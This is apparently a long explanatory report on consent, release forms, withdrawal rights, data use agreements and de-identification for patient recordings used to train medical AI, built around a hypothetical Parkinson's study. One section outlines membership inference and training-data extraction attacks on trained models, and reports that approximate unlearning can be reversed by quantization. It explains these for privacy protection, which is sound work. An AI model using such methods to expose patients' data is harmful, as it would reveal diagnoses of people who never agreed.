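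The form must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. It must also describe the data, any sharing, the kinds of institution that might receive the data, and how long they may keep them, which can be indefinitely. Unless the hospital intends to report back on each study, the form must tell people that they will not hear the details and might have refused some of the projects. A board can't drop or alter any of these elements, although it has some freedom to alter ordinary consent. Consent on these terms makes two exemptions available, one for storing the data and one for using them, each with a limited review.

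Regulators first proposed to make broad consent the only route to secondary research on biospecimens, whether or not anyone could identify the donor, according to *Implementing Regulatory Broad Consent Under the Revised Common Rule* (2021). They dropped the proposal after public comment, which removed most of the pressure on institutions to build the necessary systems. In July 2017, SACHRP approved advice, which HHS posted, listing the other ways to reuse data: study-specific consent, a waiver, another exemption, or removing identifiers so that the Common Rule no longer applies.

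Each of those spares the hospital from tracking who agreed to what. The University of Oregon's *Broad Consent* page gives the tracking burden and the alternatives as reasons for not offering broad consent, though the university may consider limited exceptions. In CPHS's *Implementation EXCEPTION to the Revised Common Rule*, the review committee of a California State University campus calls the tracking "excessively burdensome". The University of Rochester's *Exempt Status Determination* (2024) rules out the two related exemptions for a different reason, the lack of federal guidance. Three universities are too few to establish general practice, but according to *Summary of Changes to the Common Rule* from COGR, an association of research institutions, federal officials wrote in the rule's preamble that they expected broad consent to be used only where it brought net benefits.

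Institutions want general permission from patients. *Broad-scale informed consent* reports a survey of 61 research hubs in a US programme for clinical and translational science. Of these, 37 were working on some form of general consent, covering recontact, biospecimens or the sharing of clinical data. They were working on their own consent models rather than the Common Rule's. Respondents most often blamed technical problems and disruption to clinics for slow progress.

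The ban on waiving consent after a refusal makes the official version of broad consent even less attractive. Regulators had defended broad consent because it lets people say no, whereas a waiver allows research regardless of their wishes, and a waiver after a refusal would make the question pointless. Suppose the hospital offers broad consent to all 5,000 clinic patients and a quarter refuse, as happened at the Mayo Clinic. It can no longer get a waiver for the 1,250 films of those who refused. If it never asks for broad consent, it can apply for a waiver covering all 5,000 films.

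The protection also has gaps. In SACHRP's view, which HHS posted, researchers may still remove identifiers and use the data after a refusal, and the hospital may still use identifiable data for purposes other than research. The protection is therefore stronger for films than for blood-test results, which are easier to de-identify. The regulation applies to someone who "refused to consent", but its text doesn't make clear whether ignoring the letter counts as refusing.

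### What consent forms in AI trials leave out

Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, examined the consent forms of 114 trials involving AI. They searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, in June 2025 and kept the trials with public consent documents. Five researchers extracted the data after showing good agreement in a pilot on six forms.

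In 66 of the 114 forms (58 per cent), the researchers had not disclosed the type of AI or its use. Only 34 of the registry entries for the same trials had that gap, which means many teams had given the registry information they had not given participants. Twenty-one forms did not mention risk. Only 16 were both short enough to read in about ten minutes (under 15,000 characters) and readable below college level. Riskier trials did not have simpler forms.

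The gaps on data matter most for recordings:

| Topic | What the 114 forms provided |
|---|---|
| Data after withdrawal | Nothing in 51, destruction in 30, continued use in 29, the participant's choice in 4 |
| Future research | Nothing in 52, use without new consent in 31, new consent required in 23, no future use in 8 |
| Storage | Nothing in 40; where stated, on local systems (38), an institution's cloud (31) or an outside company's cloud (20), with some forms naming more than one |

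All 114 forms guaranteed the right to withdraw, but nearly half did not explain what would happen to a participant's data after withdrawal.

The sample does not represent all AI research on recordings. The Common Rule requires only federally supported clinical trials to post a consent form, so commercial studies are probably underrepresented. Most studies that reuse old recordings are not clinical trials and would not appear at all. Su and colleagues also could not see what staff told participants in person, and they did not test whether anyone understood the forms. Their proposed checklist would have researchers explain what happens to data after withdrawal and offer a choice. The proposal is sensible but has had little testing beyond a review by four experts, three in medicine and one in law.

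### What patients want to know before someone records them

Consent to a recorded doctor's visit gives some idea of how patients react to detail. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) studied software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. They observed and interviewed 18 clinicians at NYU Langone Health in New York, and surveyed 103 of its patients with experience of the software.

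When given a brief description of the tool, 84 patients (81.6 per cent) consented, compared with 57 (55.3 per cent) when given more detail about the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved. These were survey answers to sample wording, so patients may respond differently in a clinic. If the same rates applied to the Parkinson's study, the team would need to approach about 245 people to recruit 200 with the short version and about 362 with the full one. This gives a team that is behind on recruitment a reason to prefer the short version.

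Sixty-one patients did not want the software company to have their data. Almost all rated it important to know how the audio was used, where it went and who could access it. About half would hold back when discussing illegal activity, 42 when discussing sexual health and 36 when discussing mental health. A dataset of recorded consultations may therefore lack the conversations that patients find hardest, even when everyone in it agreed to be recorded.

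Lawrence and colleagues contrast this with a report from the health system Kaiser Permanente, where fewer than 0.5 per cent of patients refused similar software after standard notices such as signs or a verbal explanation. The gap is hard to interpret because the settings and questions differed, but it suggests that a low refusal rate is poor evidence of informed agreement. One physician in New York said of asking in the room, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" The researchers recommend telling patients before the visit and confirming with them just before recording.

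The New York study was about software used in care, and its participants were young, English-speaking and mostly college-educated. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, studied a similar group of 20 members of patient advisory councils in one hospital network, nearly all white. On a five-point scale, they agreed strongly that patients should know how AI is used in their care (4.48) but were close to neutral on a right to opt out (3.33). These answers were about tools that help a doctor treat them. Someone asked to donate a film to a dataset gets no treatment from it, so there is less reason to accept informing patients without giving them a choice.

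### How the Mayo Clinic asks to film consultations

The Mayo Clinic's project to film endocrinology visits has one of the more detailed published consent procedures for recordings. Research staff who do not treat the patient make the request, using a script approved by the ethics board, so patients do not have to refuse their own doctor. However, staff ask in the examination room, shortly before the visit. At later appointments, they check aloud that the patient is still comfortable with filming, and they seek new written consent only if the protocol has changed. Patients can refuse filming for one visit or all future ones, and the team records their reasons.

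Any adult guest can veto filming, and participants may pause, redirect or stop the camera at any time. Al Zahidy and colleagues also specify a small, concealed tabletop camera, so that people behave naturally. This weakens the right to pause, because someone who has forgotten the camera is unlikely to ask for it to stop before mentioning a family secret. A visible light or a reminder midway would help, but people would behave somewhat less naturally.

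The team may keep identifiable films and linked records in a research registry with no end date, and the patient's authorization for the use of health information does not expire. Using the films to train AI requires an ethics board's approval and must fall within what the patient agreed to. Beyond transcribing speech, the team plans to use software to measure gaze, smiles, nods and pitch, and to train models that interpret emotion. Patients who agreed to "AI research" may not have expected this, so a consent form should give an example of what the software will infer.

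The protocol separates leaving the study from revoking authorization. If patients leave, the team stops collecting data but may keep and use what it has, unless they also revoke permission for future use. If they do, staff remove the data from repositories where feasible, but can't retrieve anything they have already distributed. Elsewhere in the protocol, Al Zahidy and colleagues exclude withdrawn patients from the final dataset unless those patients allow the team to keep their data. The two passages may refer to different collections, the registry and the analysis dataset, but a patient could easily misunderstand which rule applies. Staff could avoid this by asking anyone who leaves, "Do you also want us to stop using the films we already have?"

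### A draft form for the Parkinson's study

The hospital's form for its 200 volunteers could cover these points in roughly this wording:

- Filming: "Staff will film your face, body and voice for about 30 minutes while you walk, sit and talk. People who see the film may be able to tell that you have Parkinson's disease."
- Other people: "Anyone who comes with you can wait out of view or sign a separate form. Staff will cut any part that shows or names someone who has not agreed."
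- Training: "Researchers will use the film to teach software to recognise Parkinson's disease. The software may also pick up other things about you, such as your age or accent."
- Outside companies: "One company will store the film and another will type out your words. Their names are on page 3. Their contracts do not let them use your film to train their own software."
- Sharing: "Please answer yes or no to each. May approved researchers elsewhere use your film? May companies use it? May the hospital put it on a public website, where anyone can copy it?"
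- The finished model: "The hospital plans to publish the trained software. It will not contain a video of you that people can play. Someone who already has a recording of you might still be able to work out that your film was used, and so learn your diagnosis."
- Money: "The hospital or a company may sell products based on this research. You will not receive a share."
- Storage: "The hospital will keep the film for ten years and then review whether it still needs it."
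- Changing your mind: "You can stop the camera at any time. If you withdraw before training starts on 1 March, staff will delete your film and leave it out of the model. After that date they will still delete the hospital's copies and leave you out of later models, but they cannot recall public copies or software that others have already downloaded."

The hospital shouldn't include any of these promises until it has checked that it can keep them. The promise about the companies' contracts depends on what those contracts say, and the promise about later models depends on keeping a list of which films were used in each training run. The team could send the form home a week ahead, with a one-page summary at the front, and have someone other than the volunteer's neurologist answer questions.

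If a board waived consent for the 5,000 clinic films, a public notice and an easy way to object would have to replace the form for those patients.

### Withdrawal and the original film

If a volunteer withdraws after filming, the hospital must first find everything it made from the recording. Besides the video, this may include an audio track, a transcript, a neurologist's scores, measurements of gait and voice, and backups. Staff can find these files by the volunteer's participant code. Destroying the key that links codes to names better protects the volunteer's privacy, but staff may then be unable to tell which files belong to the volunteer. Researchers should therefore tell volunteers the date on which they will destroy any key, since withdrawal may not be possible afterward.

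US research rules do not oblige the hospital to delete the data it finds. The Common Rule entitles Ruth to stop taking part without penalty but has no clause on erasing data. In guidance from 2010, OHRP allows investigators to keep and analyse identifiable data they collected before a participant withdrew, provided the analysis falls within the protocol that the board approved. Investigators may still agree to destroy the data. The permission would not cover training a second model that the protocol never mentioned.

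The FDA expects the trials it regulates to keep data collected before a participant withdraws, because removing people who drop out can hide a treatment's harms. A hospital running such a trial can't keep a consent form's promise to destroy that data. Su and colleagues found 30 forms that made this promise, but did not report how many were for FDA-regulated trials.

HIPAA separately lets Ruth revoke her authorization in writing at any time, except to the extent that the hospital has already acted in reliance on it. Once she does, the hospital can't make new disclosures of her film under the authorization, but HHS lets researchers keep using information they already hold where they need it to protect the integrity of the study, for example to account for her departure. HIPAA's drafters did not have trained models in mind, but the hospital could plausibly argue that it relied on her authorization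 when it trained the first model. That argument is much weaker for a new model trained after she revoked.

European law comes closer to requiring deletion. If a hospital relies on consent as its legal ground under the GDPR and a participant withdraws it, the hospital must stop using the data, and must erase them on request unless another legal ground justifies keeping them. Its use of the data before the withdrawal remains lawful. Under the EDPB draft, the hospital should also confirm the erasure to the participant, and may anonymise the data instead of deleting them. Many European research projects rely on a legal ground other than consent. Participants in those projects have a right to object, and different rules apply.

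Under the GDPR's narrow research exception, a hospital may refuse to erase data only if it has proper safeguards and erasure would be likely to make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB wants hospitals to interpret necessity strictly and judge each request individually. Its draft distinguishes large studies, where losing one person may do no serious harm, from small ones, where each participant matters a great deal. The exception would rarely cover removing Ruth from a collection of 6,200 recordings, but it might cover removing one of eight people with a rare inherited form of the disease. Long-running studies of change over time also have a stronger case while they are still in progress. A hospital that expects to use the exception should tell participants beforehand, because few would guess it exists if told only that they may withdraw at any time.

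### Copies that have already left

Deleting the hospital's files does not delete copies held elsewhere. If the hospital gave the films only to approved applicants, it can write to each of them, and a data use agreement can require them to delete a person's data on request. If it posted the films for anyone to download, it can remove Ruth from the next version but has no way to know who kept the previous one, which was the problem with the New Zealand chest X-rays.

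If a patient withdraws after publication, a journal can replace a still frame online, but not in printed copies or recorded lectures. It is therefore sensible to ask patients separately about publication, and to wait some weeks between filming and any public release, because people who regret agreeing will often do so early.

### What stays in a trained model

Each film in the training set slightly changes the model's internal numbers, called weights. When thousands of films show the same shuffling gait, they change the weights in similar ways, and no single film matters much. An unusual film, or one that appears many times, can leave a more specific trace. Ruth's film might supply hundreds of short clips to the training set, which makes such a trace more likely.

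Membership inference is one of the two main ways to detect a patient's data in a trained model. Someone who already has a recording of the patient runs it through the model and checks whether the model is unusually accurate or confident, as models tend to be on examples they were trained on. A positive result would suggest that the patient was in the dataset and, if everyone in the dataset has Parkinson's disease, that the patient has it too. The result is a probability, often a weak one, but an attacker may need to be right about only a few people.

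The second is extraction, in which the attacker gets the model to reproduce training material. This is mainly a danger with generative models, which produce images, sound or text. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) took the 350,000 most repeated images in the training set of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and had the model produce 500 pictures from each caption. They recovered about a hundred near-copies, some of them photographs of real people. That is a tiny share, even of images chosen as likely to be reproduced, but it shows that a model's weights can hold a recognisable picture. A model that returns only a score for Parkinson's disease can't leak a face so directly, but the risk would be much greater if the team published a model that generates synthetic patient videos.

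The most complete remedy is to delete Ruth's data and retrain the model from the beginning, so that her film has no influence on the new model. For a small classifier trained on 6,200 recordings, this might take hours or days on one machine, so the hospital can't easily call it impracticable. For a large general-purpose model, it can take months of computing. Retraining also doesn't change copies of the old model that people have already downloaded, or any models that companies have built on it.

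Teams can reduce the computation needed for retraining if they plan ahead. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes splitting the training data into separate groups, training one model on each and combining their answers. With ten groups of 620 recordings, Ruth's withdrawal would require retraining only one of the ten models, provided that all her clips were in the same group. The drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from less data, and the loss can be largest for rare forms of a disease. The method doesn't work on a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

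For those models, researchers have developed approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights to remove the influence of particular examples. One common approach trains the model to do worse on the examples it should forget while keeping its performance on everything else. This is fast, but it can hide information without removing it. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested language models after applying several such methods. With methods that also tried to preserve general performance, the models retained on average 21 per cent of the material they should have forgotten. Rounding the weights to four bits, a routine step that lets a model run on cheaper hardware, raised that figure to 83 per cent. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that many of them rounded to the same values as the original weights.

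That experiment used text, and a small video classifier might behave differently. The result is still a reason not to tell Ruth that approximate unlearning has deleted her data from a model. It also shows that the claim is hard to check, since a negative result from the hospital's membership test may only mean that the test was weak. Filtering a model's output to block a certain face removes even less, because anyone who has the weights can switch the filter off.

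Developers can also use differential privacy, which caps the effect of each example during training and adds random noise. This gives a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the result. To protect Ruth, the cap must apply to all her clips together. A strict limit reduces accuracy, especially with only a few hundred people. Differential privacy reduces what Ruth would gain by withdrawing from the model, but it does not give her a way to withdraw.

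The law is less settled for trained models than for files. Nothing in the Common Rule or HIPAA expressly requires a hospital to retrain a model when a participant leaves. Under the GDPR, the answer depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, European regulators declined to assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous and left the question to case-by-case assessment. If nobody could realistically extract Ruth's data from the Parkinson's classifier or learn about her by querying it, her right to erasure would cover only the films. If someone could, the hospital might have to retrain or withdraw the model, and for either it would need its records of which films went into which version.

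## What do signed release forms and data use agreements allow?

Suppose Ruth, one of the 200 volunteers in the Parkinson's study, signs the consent form and is filmed walking. The hospital may use the recording in the study the form describes. If a university in another city asks for a copy, the hospital also needs Ruth's release, and the university should sign a data use agreement before it receives the file. Ruth will probably never see that agreement, but it is the only one of the three documents that binds the university.

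Agreeing to take part in a study does not imply agreeing to release the data, because release lets different people see it. A volunteer may not mind two researchers watching her struggle out of a chair, yet not want strangers to see it. *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset from My Heart Counts, a heart-health study that Stanford University runs through a phone app. Participants could share their de-identified data either with Stanford only or with qualified researchers worldwide. Stanford may share the data of 11,894 of the 16,993 participants (70 per cent). The other 5,099 joined the study but did not release their data to outsiders. The data were step counts, heart rates and questionnaire answers, without audio or video, so refusals could well be higher for videos of faces.

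Washington State law requires everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it. UW Medicine (2023), the University of Washington's health system, warns its researchers that this agreement is not the same as informed consent to research. Showing an identifiable recording at a conference or in a journal also requires a signed authorization. If a patient objects to recording for anything beyond diagnosis or treatment, staff may not use the recording for any other purpose.

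### What a valid authorization contains

HIPAA's requirements for an authorization are in section 164.508 of the federal regulations, which the government publishes online as the eCFR. The hospital could meet them with wording like this:

| Part | Requirement | Possible wording for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| What | A specific and meaningful description of the information | "Video and sound of you walking, sitting and talking on 10 February, and your diagnosis" |
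| From whom | The people, or class of people, who may disclose it | "The hospital's Parkinson's research team" |
| To whom | The people, or class of people, who may receive it | "Researchers approved by the hospital's data access committee" |
| Why | Each purpose | "To train and test software that recognises Parkinson's disease" |
| Until when | An expiry date or event; for research, "none" is enough | "This permission has no end date" |
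| Signature | The patient's signature and the date, or a representative's signature and authority to sign | "Signed by Ruth, or by her legal representative (state relationship)" |
| Right to revoke | How to cancel in writing, and the exceptions | "You can cancel by writing to the address below. The hospital cannot undo what it has already done" |
| Effect of refusing | Whether treatment, payment or insurance depends on signing | "Your care does not depend on signing" |
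| Redisclosure | A warning that recipients may pass the information on and HIPAA may stop protecting it | "People who receive your film could share it, and US health privacy law may no longer protect it" |

The hospital must write the form in plain language and give Ruth a signed copy. An authorization is invalid if a required part is missing, if it has expired, or if the hospital knows that Ruth has revoked it. It is also invalid if the hospital knows that something important in it is false, such as a promise to keep the films on a locked server when the team has already arranged to post them.

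These requirements still allow broad releases. The recipient can be a class of people, so a form could name "researchers worldwide". A research authorization can also last indefinitely. When a patient has signed an authorization, HIPAA doesn't require the hospital to limit the disclosure to the minimum necessary or the recipient to sign a data use agreement. Under a broadly worded authorization, a film of Ruth's face could go to an outside laboratory without a contract unless the hospital adds one.

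If a company pays the hospital for the films, HIPAA generally treats the disclosure as a sale, and the authorization must state that the hospital will receive payment. A fee that covers only the cost of preparing and sending research data doesn't make it a sale. The Common Rule's consent elements don't include this requirement for recordings. Under HIPAA, patients would therefore learn that a company had bought their films, but not necessarily that the hospital was selling a model trained on them.

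The hospital may combine the authorization with the research consent in one document. In a trial that offers treatment, it can require patients to authorize the trial's own use of their data before treating them. If the hospital uses the same document to ask patients to put their data in a repository for other research, it must keep that request separate and let patients opt in. Ruth's study offers no treatment, but the same layout would suit it, with one signature for taking part and a separate choice for each kind of release.

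### Does a recorded therapy session get extra protection?

Some people with Parkinson's disease also have depression, so the team might want to study their speech in recordings of therapy sessions. HIPAA has a stricter rule for psychotherapy notes. These are notes, in any medium, that a mental health professional makes to document or analyse a counselling conversation and keeps separate from the medical record. They exclude medication details, session times, test results, and summaries of diagnosis, symptoms or progress.

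A hospital needs the patient's authorization for nearly every use or disclosure of psychotherapy notes. HHS applies this even to sharing them with another clinician treating the patient. The exceptions include the therapist's own use in treatment, supervised training within the hospital, and certain legal duties, but not a research waiver from an ethics board. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Organization Policy on the Use or Disclosure of Psychotherapy Notes for Research* (2007) therefore bars its boards from waiving authorization. Researchers there must use a separate form, because HIPAA does not allow them to combine permission for these notes with study consent. Only people or organisations listed on the form may receive the notes.

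HIPAA's definition of psychotherapy notes does not mention recordings of the session itself. The words "in any medium" support including them, but HHS's 2000 explanation of the rule suggests that most research recordings do not qualify. According to that explanation, reprinted in the law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, notes a therapist routinely shares with others are by definition not psychotherapy notes. HHS had in mind the private "process notes" that some therapists keep to remember a conversation, which are of little use to anyone else and must not be the only source of information critical to treatment or payment.

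A therapist who tapes a session and keeps the tape in a separate file to prepare for the next one therefore has a good case for the stricter protection given to psychotherapy notes. The case is weak for a recording made for a research dataset, because its purpose is to let other people study the conversation. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that mental health providers increasingly use AI to record conversations. If software drafts a summary from such a recording and the summary goes into the medical record, it is not a psychotherapy note. The status of the audio is less clear, and would depend on whether anyone keeps it, where, and for whose use.

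As a result, a word-for-word recording may, oddly, get less protection than a therapist's written impressions of the same session. HHS accepted in 2000 that the special protection does not extend to the same information kept elsewhere. The recording still has HIPAA's ordinary protection. HHS confirms in the rulemaking (Indian Health Service copy) that the rule covers photographs and transcribed material held by a healthcare provider. But a board could legally waive authorization for research on the recording. The team would do better to ask for a separate signature for any therapy recording, whatever its legal category.

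### Limited data sets and why face video rarely fits

A hospital can also share some health information for research without asking patients, if it removes the most direct identifiers and the recipient signs a data use agreement. HIPAA calls the result a limited data set. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* lists 16 kinds of identifier the hospital must remove, including names, street addresses, phone numbers, record numbers, device serial numbers, voice prints, and full-face photographs "and any comparable images". The hospital may keep full dates, towns and postcodes, which HIPAA's standard list for de-identified data restricts.

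This route is useful for body signals. The hospital could send a university Ruth's wrist-sensor readings with the date and time of each tremor. Researchers need those times to see how symptoms change between doses of medication. The hospital could also send walking speeds measured from her film.

An ordinary film of a patient's face does not qualify as de-identified. The hospital could blur the face and remove the sound, but only if the model needs neither. Audio is harder to classify because the regulation lists voice prints as identifiers, and lawyers can disagree about whether a plain recording of a voice counts as one. UW Medicine considers a recording de-identified only after the voice is masked. The hospital must also remove the identifiers of relatives and household members, such as a husband's face in the background or his name in the conversation.

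A limited data set is still protected health information. Removing the listed identifiers also does not determine whether the Common Rule applies, because that rule has its own test.

### Five kinds of release

For recordings that do show a face or carry a voice, the release form should let the patient choose who may see them. The choices differ most in what the hospital can do if the patient later regrets agreeing:

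| Release | Who can see the film | What the hospital can do after a change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Research team only | Study staff and contractors | Delete every copy it controls |
| Approved researchers | People the holder has checked, who sign an agreement | Tell each recipient to delete the film |
| Teaching | Students or trainees in a class | Stop showing it, if nobody received a copy |
| Publication of clips | Readers and conference audiences | Ask the publisher to remove the online version |
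| Open download | Anyone | Remove it from its own website |

Consent forms need to be specific even when they allow only the most restricted use of recordings. For recordings made at a therapy clinic, the University of Memphis requires the forms to state whether the recordings will leave the clinic, what researchers will use them for and how long they will keep them. In its sample wording, trained graduate students code the therapist's speech from anonymous audio and then destroy the audio.

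Release forms should have separate questions about teaching and publication. One patient may be happy for medical students to see a 20-second clip but not want the whole film in a dataset. Another may feel the opposite, because a dataset of thousands of films draws less attention to her than a lecture about her alone. A form on which each level of permission includes the ones below it would suit neither patient.

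Databrary is a video library for behavioural research based at New York University. Many of its films show children, whose faces and voices are often what researchers want to study, so Databrary leaves the films unaltered and limits who can watch them. Researchers must apply for access, and their institution must sign an agreement with the library. Participants decide whether approved users may see their recordings and, separately, whether those users may show excerpts in talks or classes. Databrary recommends asking for this release separately from study consent and after filming, when people know what was recorded. The Parkinson's team could do the same, so that Ruth would decide about publication after seeing herself on screen.

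One approval gives a user access to much of Databrary's shared library. This makes browsing easy, which is useful because researchers in the field often don't know what they will find until they watch. The weakness is that Databrary doesn't review every new research idea before a user opens a video.

OpenMHC participants had a simpler choice between "narrow" and "broad" sharing. The refusals removed a smaller share of the data than of the participants, since those in the release had contributed roughly five-sixths of the recorded hours. If the Parkinson's volunteers agreed at the same 70 per cent rate, the hospital could share 140 of its 200 films.

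Schuetz and colleagues plan to keep the data from participants who chose "Stanford only" as a private test set for future competitions, in which outside teams would submit models for Stanford to score. If Stanford runs the models itself, the data never leave the university, which respects the participants' literal choice. These participants might still be surprised that their heart rates will be used to rank other people's software. A sentence on the consent screen explaining this use would have avoided the surprise.

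The release form should also mention trained models. OpenMHC's researchers published model weights alongside the data, and a person could reasonably agree to the release of only one.

### What a data use agreement forbids

HIPAA prescribes the minimum contents of a data use agreement for a limited data set, and institutions often use similar terms for other recordings. The agreement must set out the permitted uses and who may receive the data. The recipient must promise to:

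- use or disclose the data only as the agreement or the law allows
- protect the data with appropriate safeguards
- report any use outside the agreement that it learns of
- hold its agents to the same restrictions
- make no attempt to identify or contact the people in the data.

HIPAA doesn't require a data use agreement to set an end date, make the recipient delete the files, let the hospital inspect the recipient's computers, or cover trained models. A hospital that wants these terms has to add them. For the Parkinson's films, the most important additions would be a duty to delete a volunteer's film on request and a rule on whether the recipient may publish a model trained on the films.

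A data access committee decides who may sign a data use agreement. The committee usually includes researchers and someone who knows privacy law, and sometimes patients. It checks who the applicants are, whether their institution will take responsibility, where they will store the files, and whether the project fits what participants agreed to.

That last check depends on the wording of the release form. Suppose a university wants the 140 films for building a model to predict falls. Ruth's authorization allows the hospital to share her film to train and test software that recognises Parkinson's disease. Predicting falls is a different purpose, so the committee should refuse or ask the volunteers again, even though most would probably approve. If the form had said "research on Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders", the committee could have agreed, but Ruth would have known less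 about what she was allowing.

Suppose a company applies for films to build software that screens callers to an insurance line. The data access committee could supply only the films of volunteers who accepted use by companies, or refuse altogether because the product might harm people with the disease. The Common Rule's limit on weighing long-range effects doesn't bind this committee, so it may be the only body with a clear opportunity to object.

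### Sending recordings to commercial AI services

A researcher with approved access who uploads a transcript to a commercial chatbot for a summary, or a film for a description of what happens in it, discloses the file to the company that runs the chatbot. A data use agreement may forbid this even if it never mentions AI, because the recipient must hold its agents to the same restrictions, and the company's standard consumer terms are unlikely to include them.

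PhysioNet, a repository of clinical data and physiological signals run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told its users in April 2023 that its agreement for restricted data bars them from sending the data to online services such as ChatGPT or through AI companies' APIs. It recommended particular cloud services instead, with settings that keep the provider's staff from reviewing the data. The same model may be available through both routes, but under different contracts and settings.

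A hospital may send dictation to a transcription company under a HIPAA business associate contract, which binds the company to protect the information, and it could use an AI company in the same way. That contract doesn't cover a university that later receives the recordings. To send them to such a company, the university needs the hospital's permission and its own terms with the company.

The simplest rule for the Parkinson's films would let recipients run AI models on their own machines and require written approval before they use any outside service. This would be less convenient for recipients, since the strongest models are often available only through a company's servers.

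### The NIH proposal on controlled access

So far, the choice between open and controlled release has been largely up to the hospital and its committee. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, has proposed a policy that would decide much of this. NIH (2025) published a draft in December 2025 and gave the public 90 days to comment. The policy would cover all NIH-supported research that generates human data, whatever the type of grant.

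It lists 11 kinds of data that would need controlled access, and patient recordings fall under several of them:

- Imaging of the face or head includes photographs, ultrasound, X-rays and other scans, so it would cover both a film of Ruth's face and a scan of her brain.
- Personal health data include symptoms, diagnoses and exercise logs, so they would probably cover wrist-sensor readings and a film with a blurred face.
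- Individual-level clinical trial data would cover recordings from each participant in a trial.
- Biometric identifiers include voice prints and gait, but only when someone has enrolled them in a system for recognising people.

Researchers could share these data openly in two situations. The first is when federal law or an international agreement requires or authorises it. The second is when participants have given informed consent that explicitly states that the data will be open without controls, and the institution has reviewed the data and found that sharing them poses very low risk. Even if Ruth ticked "yes" to the public website, the hospital would still have to judge the risk, and it would seldom find very low risk in a film that shows her face and reveals her illness. The 5,000 clinic patients never consented to open sharing without controls.

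The draft also defines controlled access more strictly than many repositories do. Someone must review each request in advance and confirm who is asking. The repository must meet a recognised security standard and restrict sharing with countries that the US government has named as security concerns. Registration alone would not qualify. OpenMHC uses a click-through agreement on Harvard Dataverse, a public data repository, and its researchers describe its access category as registration or a light-touch request. A new NIH-funded dataset on those terms would probably need more checks. Data shared before the policy took effect could stay open, though NIH would want holders to assess the risk.

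Schuetz and colleagues argue that strict access controls have held back research on wearable devices. They cite All of Us, a large US health study with Fitbit data from more than 30,000 people, which approved researchers can analyse only on the study's own platform. They say this makes it hard for most groups to train large models. The argument for looser access is stronger for step counts than for recordings of faces. NIH asked for comments on the list, so a team it funds should check the final text before promising volunteers anything about open release.

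### What a signature binds after someone copies the file

If a departing student at an approved university takes home its copy of Ruth's film and posts it on a file-sharing site, the university has broken its agreement with the hospital. The strangers who download the film have not signed the agreement, so it gives the hospital no claim against them, although other laws might. Revoking Ruth's authorization would not recall their copies.

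Ruth can do little to enforce the rules herself. HIPAA doesn't let patients sue for a violation, though she can complain to HHS. She is also not normally a party to the contract between the hospital and the university. Some state laws might give her a claim, but she would first have to discover the leak and show where it came from.

The hospital is better placed, but HIPAA doesn't expressly require it to check for violations and gives it little reason to. If it knows that the recipient of a limited data set has a pattern of serious violations, it must try to stop them and, if that fails, stop sharing data with it and report the problem to HHS. A recipient that is a healthcare provider or insurer covered by HIPAA breaks federal rules if it violates the agreement. A start-up or foreign university usually only breaches a contract, and the hospital may have to sue abroad to enforce a contract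 with a foreign recipient.

Repositories can penalize a violation more quickly, by cutting off the researcher's access and informing the employer, but only if they notice it. In its draft, NIH cites a recommendation from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that NIH proactively monitor whether researchers follow the security rules for human genomic data. Genomic data have had formal access controls for years, so hospital recordings under newer and looser agreements are unlikely to be supervised more closely.

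Hospitals can make enforcement easier before they share any films. They can require the university to sign as well as the individual researcher, who may have no assets and may change jobs. They can put a different hidden mark in each recipient's copy so that a leaked film can be traced to that recipient, although editing or compression may destroy the mark. Or they can keep the films on their own servers and let researchers run their software there, as All of Us does. A user could still photograph the screen, but nobody would receive files showing all 140 faces. For a collection this small, the hospital could probably afford the computing that outside teams would need.

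## Can a recording of a face or voice be made anonymous?

The hospital would need far fewer forms and contracts if it could make Ruth's film anonymous. HIPAA does not restrict de-identified data, so the hospital could give them to anyone without her authorization or a data use agreement. But it can rarely de-identify a film of her face and voice without losing much of what a Parkinson's model has to learn. It can lower the risk that someone identifies her, and researchers can measure by how much. Data that pass HIPAA's de-identification test may still not count as anonymised under European law.

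### The two HIPAA routes

The simpler route, called Safe Harbor, works from a list. Under the rule in the eCFR, the hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or to her relatives, employers or household members:

- **Name and contact details:** names, phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, and places smaller than a state (the first three digits of a postcode may stay if the area has more than 20,000 people)
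- **Dates:** every date tied to the patient except the year, and any age over 89
- **Account numbers:** social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- **Devices and internet:** vehicle identifiers, device serial numbers, web addresses and IP addresses
- **The body:** biometric identifiers "including finger and voice prints", and full-face photographs and comparable images
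- **Everything else:** any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* defines this as clear and direct knowledge. If a record gives a patient's occupation as former president of the state university, deleting the name is not enough. The hospital also fails the test if a recipient has told it that they can work out who the patients are. Having read studies on re-identification doesn't count, because HHS doesn't expect a hospital to assume that every recipient has those researchers' skills. A hospital could therefore know about all the experiments described below and still use Safe Harbor.

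The other route is expert determination. Someone experienced in statistical methods must find and document that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HHS does not require the expert to hold a particular degree and sets no numerical limit on the risk. For comparison, *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) cites a threshold of 0.09, or about one chance in 11, from the privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada.

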